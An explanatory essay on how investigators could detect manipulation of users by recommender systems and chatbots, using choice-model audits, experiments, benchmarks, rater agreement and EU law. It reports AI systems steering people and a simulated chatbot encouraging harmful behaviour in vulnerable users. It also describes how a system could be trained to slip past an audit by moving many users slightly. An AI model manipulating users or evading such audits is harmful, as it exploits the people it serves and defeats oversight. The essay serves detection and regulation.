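Suppose someone who used to open a Spanish-learning app once a day now opens it four times. To prove that the app manipulated them, an investigator would have to show that their behaviour really changed, that the app caused the change, and that it did so in a way the person didn't notice or wouldn't endorse. The first condition fails if the person always practises more before a holiday. The second fails if they have an exam next month and would have opened the app more often anyway. The third fails if they asked for extra reminders and are pleased that they work.

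No single kind of evidence can show whether someone's choices changed, what caused the change, and whether they would endorse it. A record of their choices can reveal a change but rarely its cause. An experiment can establish the cause, though usually only for a group. Only the person knows what they would endorse, but people are unreliable at reporting influences they haven't noticed.

### Signs of steering in records of choices

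In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to identify people whom a reward schedule is steering. They fit a recurrent network with only four units to a person's choices, then examine where the network's preference settles if the same event keeps repeating.

The Q-learning player with the red and blue boxes shows what this means. If red has a value of 0.36 and the player keeps finding it empty, the value falls to 0.29, then 0.23, and gets ever closer to 0. A value of 0 is a fixed point, because another empty box would leave it unchanged. A network fitted to a real person also has fixed points, but they can be anywhere. Researchers can often find one by feeding the network the same event over and over, such as choosing the first option and winning nothing, until its preference stops moving. George and colleagues express that preference as log-odds:

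log-odds = ln(probability of choosing the option ÷ probability of not choosing it)

In a game with two options, the fixed point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under an adversary. If both numbers refer to the option the adversary favoured, which seems the natural reading, the modelled probability of choosing that option after a long run of unrewarded choices rose from 44 to 75 per cent. In another abstract for the same paper, George and colleagues report that the fixed points after rewarded choices didn't shift significantly. This fits the strategy of Dezfouli's adversary, which used few rewards to keep players on the target once they had settled there.

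The proposed audit would fit such a network to each user's records, calculate this fixed point and flag anyone whose value had drifted outside the normal range for people who weren't being steered. It would miss some people whom a system had tried to steer, because 36 per cent of the people in the study resisted the adversary.

The method is at an early stage. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper twice on its website, but neither entry shows whether it appeared in the main programme or at a workshop. The abstracts don't name the source of the data, but the tasks match the first two of Dezfouli's games, so the study probably reanalyses records from those experiments. George and colleagues describe the audit as deployable, but neither abstract reports a test outside the laboratory or an estimate of how often the audit would miss a steered user or flag an unsteered one.

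A fixed point can also overstate how much people's behaviour changed. In the game where players press a bar unless they see a no-go image, the fixed point for no-go images moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If these values are the log-odds of pressing, the probability of pressing rose from about 6 to 79 per cent. If the data did come from Dezfouli's experiment, players' actual error rate on those images rose only from 27 to 33 per cent. The fixed point describes behaviour in an endless run of no-go images, but only a tenth of the images in the game were no-go.

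Fitting a network to one person also takes a lot of choices. The two-square game lasted 100 rounds, while Ji-An and colleagues needed 350 choices to model one mouse, even with help from a larger network. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) concludes that short sequences of choices don't guarantee a unique answer. It simulated players whose choices mixed a response to rewards with a tendency to repeat or switch, then tried to recover the mixture from the choices alone. When one tendency was weak, the fitting procedure often left it out. A user's fixed point could therefore drift because the procedure had produced a different explanation of much the same behaviour.

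George and colleagues also claim they can predict who is susceptible before any steering begins. The shift had a correlation of −0.60 with the baseline fixed point and was 0.86 units smaller for each extra unit of log-odds at baseline. If they measured susceptibility as the change from baseline, chance could produce much of this pattern. Someone whose baseline estimate happens to be too low will probably get a more typical estimate next time, which looks like a large shift. If the baseline estimates were pure noise, the slope would be −1. They could check this by using half of each person's baseline choices to predict the shift and the other half to measure it.

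Even a perfect measurement would show only that someone's preference had become hard to change, not what caused it. A person might keep going to a café after several bad coffees because an algorithm timed its discounts well, or because they met their partner there. A useful test would compare people facing an adversary with people playing an honest game in which one option pays out more often. If the fixed point rose as much in the honest game, the audit would be detecting loyalty rather than manipulation.

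### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose an audit flags 80 per cent of manipulated users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. A platform has 100,000 users and is manipulating 1 per cent of them. The audit would flag 800 of the 1,000 manipulated users, but also 4,950 of the other 99,000. Only about 14 per cent of its flags would be right:

share of flags that are right = 800 / (800 + 4,950) = 0.14

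Even if the audit found all 1,000 manipulated users, their share of those flagged would rise only to 17 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 0.5 per cent instead would raise it to 62 per cent, but an auditor who widens the normal range to do this will also miss more manipulated users. Repeating the test would falsely flag more people. If an auditor tested everyone monthly and the errors were independent, about 46 per cent of the unmanipulated users would get at least one false flag in a year.

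An investigator who only wants to know whether the platform manipulates people can avoid this problem by comparing groups. The company could randomly assign some users to its usual ranking and others to a ranking that can't steer them. The false-alarm rate should be the same in both groups, so a difference in the share of users flagged would be evidence that the usual ranking manipulates people. If it manipulates 1 per cent of users, the audit will flag 5.75 per cent of that group and 5 per cent of the other. With about 14,000 people in each group, the investigator would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the ranking manipulated 20 per cent of users, about 75 people in each group would be enough. The comparison can't show whether the platform manipulated a particular user, which matters to someone seeking compensation but much less to a regulator deciding whether to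 order a change.

The investigator still has to test each person separately and then count the flags, because pooling everyone's choices into one record can reverse a pattern. *Better Behavioral Prediction* describes a simulated game in which players who almost always switched earned more rewards than players who almost always stayed. Anyone who pooled their choices would find more switching after rewards and could wrongly conclude that rewards made players switch.

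A company that knew about the audit could also train its system to pass. If the training penalised pushing anyone's fixed point outside the normal range, the system might learn to move many people slightly instead of a few people a long way. An auditor who only counted flags would miss this, but might detect it by comparing the two groups' average behaviour.

### Whether people notice

The simplest method is to ask people whether something is steering them. Because the question can prompt people to say yes, the answers mean little unless an experimenter also asks people who were not steered. For example, if 60 per cent of steered players say that a game influenced them, and 55 per cent of unsteered players say the same, most of the yes answers reflect general suspicion.

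After the two-square game, an experimenter could ask players how many rewards each square had held. Both held 25, so if steered players gave a higher number for the target square than for the other, and players on a random schedule didn't, the steering would have created a false belief without most players noticing. Confident claims to have spotted a pattern are less informative than answers to this factual question, as the RaCaS team's colleagues showed.

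People's opinion of a system may not help them detect manipulation either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, participants found Gemini more knowledgeable, helpful and enjoyable when it discussed investments or policies than when it discussed food supplements, the subject on which it influenced them least. Three subjects are too few to establish a rule, and the supplement task differed in other ways, including unusually persuasive information cards for the comparison group. But the result gives no reason to expect successful influence to feel unpleasant.

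Self-report is more useful for finding out what people would endorse. Carroll and colleagues suggest, for example, asking users in advance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. They point out that a platform may have a direct conflict of interest with users who want to spend less time there.

Researchers usually explain any deception at the end of an experiment, which gives them a good opportunity to ask participants whether they endorse the influence. Google DeepMind's participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a quiz to check that they had understood it. An experimenter could then let people revise their decision. A second group would get the same chance before hearing the explanation, to show how many people change their minds anyway. If far more people in the first group reversed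 their decision after learning about the hidden goal, they probably didn't endorse the influence.

### Experiments on the system

A company can measure how its ranking affects people by withholding it from a random sample of users, for months if necessary. The two groups should differ only in the ranking, so a lasting difference in what they buy, watch or believe is good evidence that the ranking caused it. But these experiments usually compare averages, which can hide effects on individuals when the system treats every user differently.

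Suppose an online shop sells two phones and earns more from one or the other depending on the customer's contract. Its program steers half the customers towards each phone, so total sales of each might not change. An auditor could still detect the steering by making the program record which phone it would promote to each customer, including a group of customers it is kept from influencing. If customers buy the recorded phone more often when the program can influence them, it is steering them.

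Steering that affects only a few people is also hard to detect because it barely changes the average across all users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent of users who would approve of it. If a real chatbot raised the monthly share of such users who did something harmful from 10 to 40 per cent, and left everyone else at 10 per cent, the overall average would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. An investigator would need about 40,000 people in each of two comparison groups for a good chance of detecting that rise. If the investigator could identify the vulnerable users beforehand, about 30 in each group would be enough. Finding those 60 would mean screening about 3,000 people, which is still far easier than recruiting 80,000.

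Outsiders usually can't withhold a ranking from a platform's users, but they can create accounts that imitate users. For example, if two new accounts differ only in stated age and one consistently receives more diet videos, the system is probably responding to age. De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps in a similar way. Such an audit can show what a system does to a certain type of user, but not whether it changes a real person's behaviour. A system that adapts to years of someone's history may also treat a week-old account quite differently.

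An audit that relied on simulated users alone could overstate how often a chatbot manipulates real people. Google DeepMind's model used manipulative tactics more often in conversations with simulated users than in conversations with real ones, whether or not its instructions mentioned such tactics. The researchers think this is because simulated users interact with the model differently.

A third design compares the usual ranking with a neutral one, such as chronological order, for the same person, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. This suits personalised feeds but captures only one moment. Someone's chronological feed already reflects the accounts that earlier rankings led them to follow, and people may write their posts partly to rank well. The neutral feed could therefore contain some of the influence the audit is meant to measure, which would make the difference look too small.

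All of these designs except simulated accounts need some cooperation from the company or its users. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies rarely permit research that could embarrass them. Twitter published parts of its ranking code in 2023, but not the trained weights, which an auditor would need most.

Manipulation is also hard to detect when no record of it survives. Carroll and colleagues describe the legal scholar Willis's concern that companies may generate so many personalised advertisements that they can't monitor them all or recover them afterwards. Nobody could then examine the lost advertisements. Even when an advertisement survives, courts often ask whether it would mislead a reasonable person, which makes little sense if a program aimed it at one person at a particular time of day.

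### Classifying conversations

People or software can search the text of a chatbot conversation for manipulation. Several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) do this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark that checks single replies for flattery, attempts to keep users talking and other manipulative patterns. Newer benchmarks use longer exchanges. DeceptionBench examines a model's written reasoning in healthcare, economic and social situations. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse to persuade people by unethical means, and OpenDeception uses simulated conversations between AI agents.

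These benchmarks are easy to repeat whenever a developer releases a new model, so they are useful for finding out what the model tends to write. But they can't measure whether the model's tactics work, and in Google DeepMind's experiments, using more tactics usually made little difference.

The labels themselves may be unreliable. People must first decide which replies are manipulative, and researchers then score the software against their decisions. If raters disagree, the software can't agree with all of them. Researchers often measure agreement between raters after allowing for chance:

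agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 10 per cent of replies manipulative. If they chose those replies at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of all replies, mostly on ones that neither labelled manipulative. If they agree on 85 per cent, their agreement beyond chance is only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that matched one rater 85 per cent of the time would seem accurate, but might have learned very little. Combining many raters' labels helps if they disagree because of lapses in attention, but not if they disagree about what manipulation is.

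Google DeepMind's team used a language model to look for eight manipulation tactics. They checked its judgements of 499 replies against 5,401 judgements by crowd-workers, as well as others by experts and the researchers. If each crowd-worker judgement covered one tactic in one reply, there were on average about 1.35 for each tactic in each reply, too few to measure agreement well on every tactic. The team counted tactics only in conversations about public policy, because they hadn't checked the model on the other subjects.

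The judge's errors matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose it detected 80 per cent of manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. It found tactics in 8.8 per cent of replies when the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The true rate would then be about 5 per cent:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.088 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05

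More than half the flagged replies would be false alarms. The 30.3 per cent rate for the model instructed to manipulate would change much less, to about 34 per cent. These error rates are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't compare two models with low rates of manipulation without knowing how often the judge is wrong.

Checking text against a list of tactics will also miss influence that looks like honest argument. If a program picks a true argument because the reader is unlikely to check it, the wording will not reveal that reason. An investigator could learn more from the model's instructions or training objective.

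Results from one country may not apply in another. In the study, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while outcomes in the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in only 5 of 14. A developer that tested a chatbot only on British users could therefore misjudge its effects in India.

### What the EU's ban requires

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all the conditions in the table. The second column lists evidence that could help prove each one.

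| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Messages, rankings, instructions and training objectives |
| Its objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Tests of what people understood when they decided |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | A randomly chosen group without the system |
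| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Records of financial losses, illness or other damage |

The law applies whether a technique is meant to distort people's behaviour or only has that effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company intended it. A company could still argue that a technique its program found by trial and error wasn't "purposefully" manipulative, at least until the company had seen evidence of the effect.

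Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. As under Article 5(1)(a), the system's objective or effect must be to materially distort behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. But the regulator doesn't have to show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The list of vulnerabilities leaves out gullibility, so in a case like the chatbot that encouraged drug use among gullible simulated users, a regulator would have to connect the gullibility to age, for example, or use Article 5(1)(a).

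Significant harm is the hardest condition to test in advance. In the RaCaS experiment, steering cost players about three cents each. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to participants. They can show that a system changes decisions, and how, but someone else must find out how much such decisions harm people outside the laboratory. Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that taking £2 from each of ten million people is significant.

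The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). One example in the guidelines, according to Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026), is a game that uses AI to monitor children's behaviour and gives them personalised rewards that encourage addiction. Another is a system that targets older people with deceptive offers. Like the laboratory adversaries, the game adjusts rewards to each player's behaviour, but an investigator would also have to show that the children suffered or were likely to suffer significant harm.

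The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) aren't binding, and sources disagree about whether the Commission has formally adopted them. A library of material on deceptive design dates them to 29 July 2025, but Simont Braun wrote in January 2026 that they still needed formal approval.

Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act*. No regulator appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by late 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose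 models and run its own evaluations. Makers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation.

On 29 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about safety, security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, copyright and training data. The safety questions may address manipulation, but nothing public indicates that it was their main subject.

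Since August, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are automated, but users who know this can still be influenced covertly. Participants in Google DeepMind's investment and health experiments thought they were testing an AI service and didn't know it had a hidden goal.

A newer ban in the same article uses a test that could suit learned manipulation better. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can break this rule even if such images aren't the system's purpose, as long as the system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation would let regulators act on repeated tests without waiting for proof of significant harm.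 But manipulation is harder to recognise than a banned image, which an inspector can identify by looking at it, so regulators would still need most of the evidence described above.

### Whether researchers can get the data

The company that runs a feed usually has the best evidence about it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers some access to that evidence. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must assess the risks their algorithms create, including to mental health and elections, commission independent audits, and offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling.

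That last duty gives researchers a neutral ranking to compare with the usual one. People who choose the neutral ranking probably differ from other users, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. But researchers could recruit volunteers and randomly ask half of them to switch for a few months. They could then measure lasting changes without needing the company to withhold anything.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of data covered by Article 40 of the DSA. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required large platforms to give eligible researchers access to data that anyone can see, such as public posts. Article 40(4) lets researchers apply through national regulators for data the public can't see, but it came fully into effect only in October 2025. Article 40(4) matters more for detecting manipulation, because public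 posts show what people wrote but not what the algorithm showed each user, in what order, or how long they looked at it.

Even public data has been hard to get. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. This was its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. X had approved only about 5 per cent of researchers' requests, according to *Digital Services Act*, a commentary in the German outlet Netzpolitik. The Commission decided that taking more than two months over a request is an unlawful delay, and that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically without a platform's permission.

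Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, reports that on 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises to improve researchers' access to data. X agreed to provide generous free access and to change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from collecting data automatically. Samuel cautions that the Commission disclosed little about how this will work. None of the applications to X in one public tracker had led to direct access.

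The same decision contains the closest thing so far to an EU penalty for manipulating users. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains that the Commission found X's blue checkmark deceptive under Article 25, which covers site design. The mark once meant that Twitter had confirmed who someone was. X kept its look but gave it to anonymous paying subscribers after a human review that averaged between 53 and 79 seconds. This exploited the sensible shortcut of trusting an account that somebody has checked. But X's managers designed the scheme, and anyone could see the mark, so the Commission didn't have to work out what an algorithm had learned about individual users.

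In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services under the strictest rules. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for large AI services. In principle, researchers can now apply under Article 40(4) for data about how ChatGPT treats different users. But conversations are much more private than public posts, so researchers would probably have to settle for records without names, or for analysis that they design and the company runs on its own computers.
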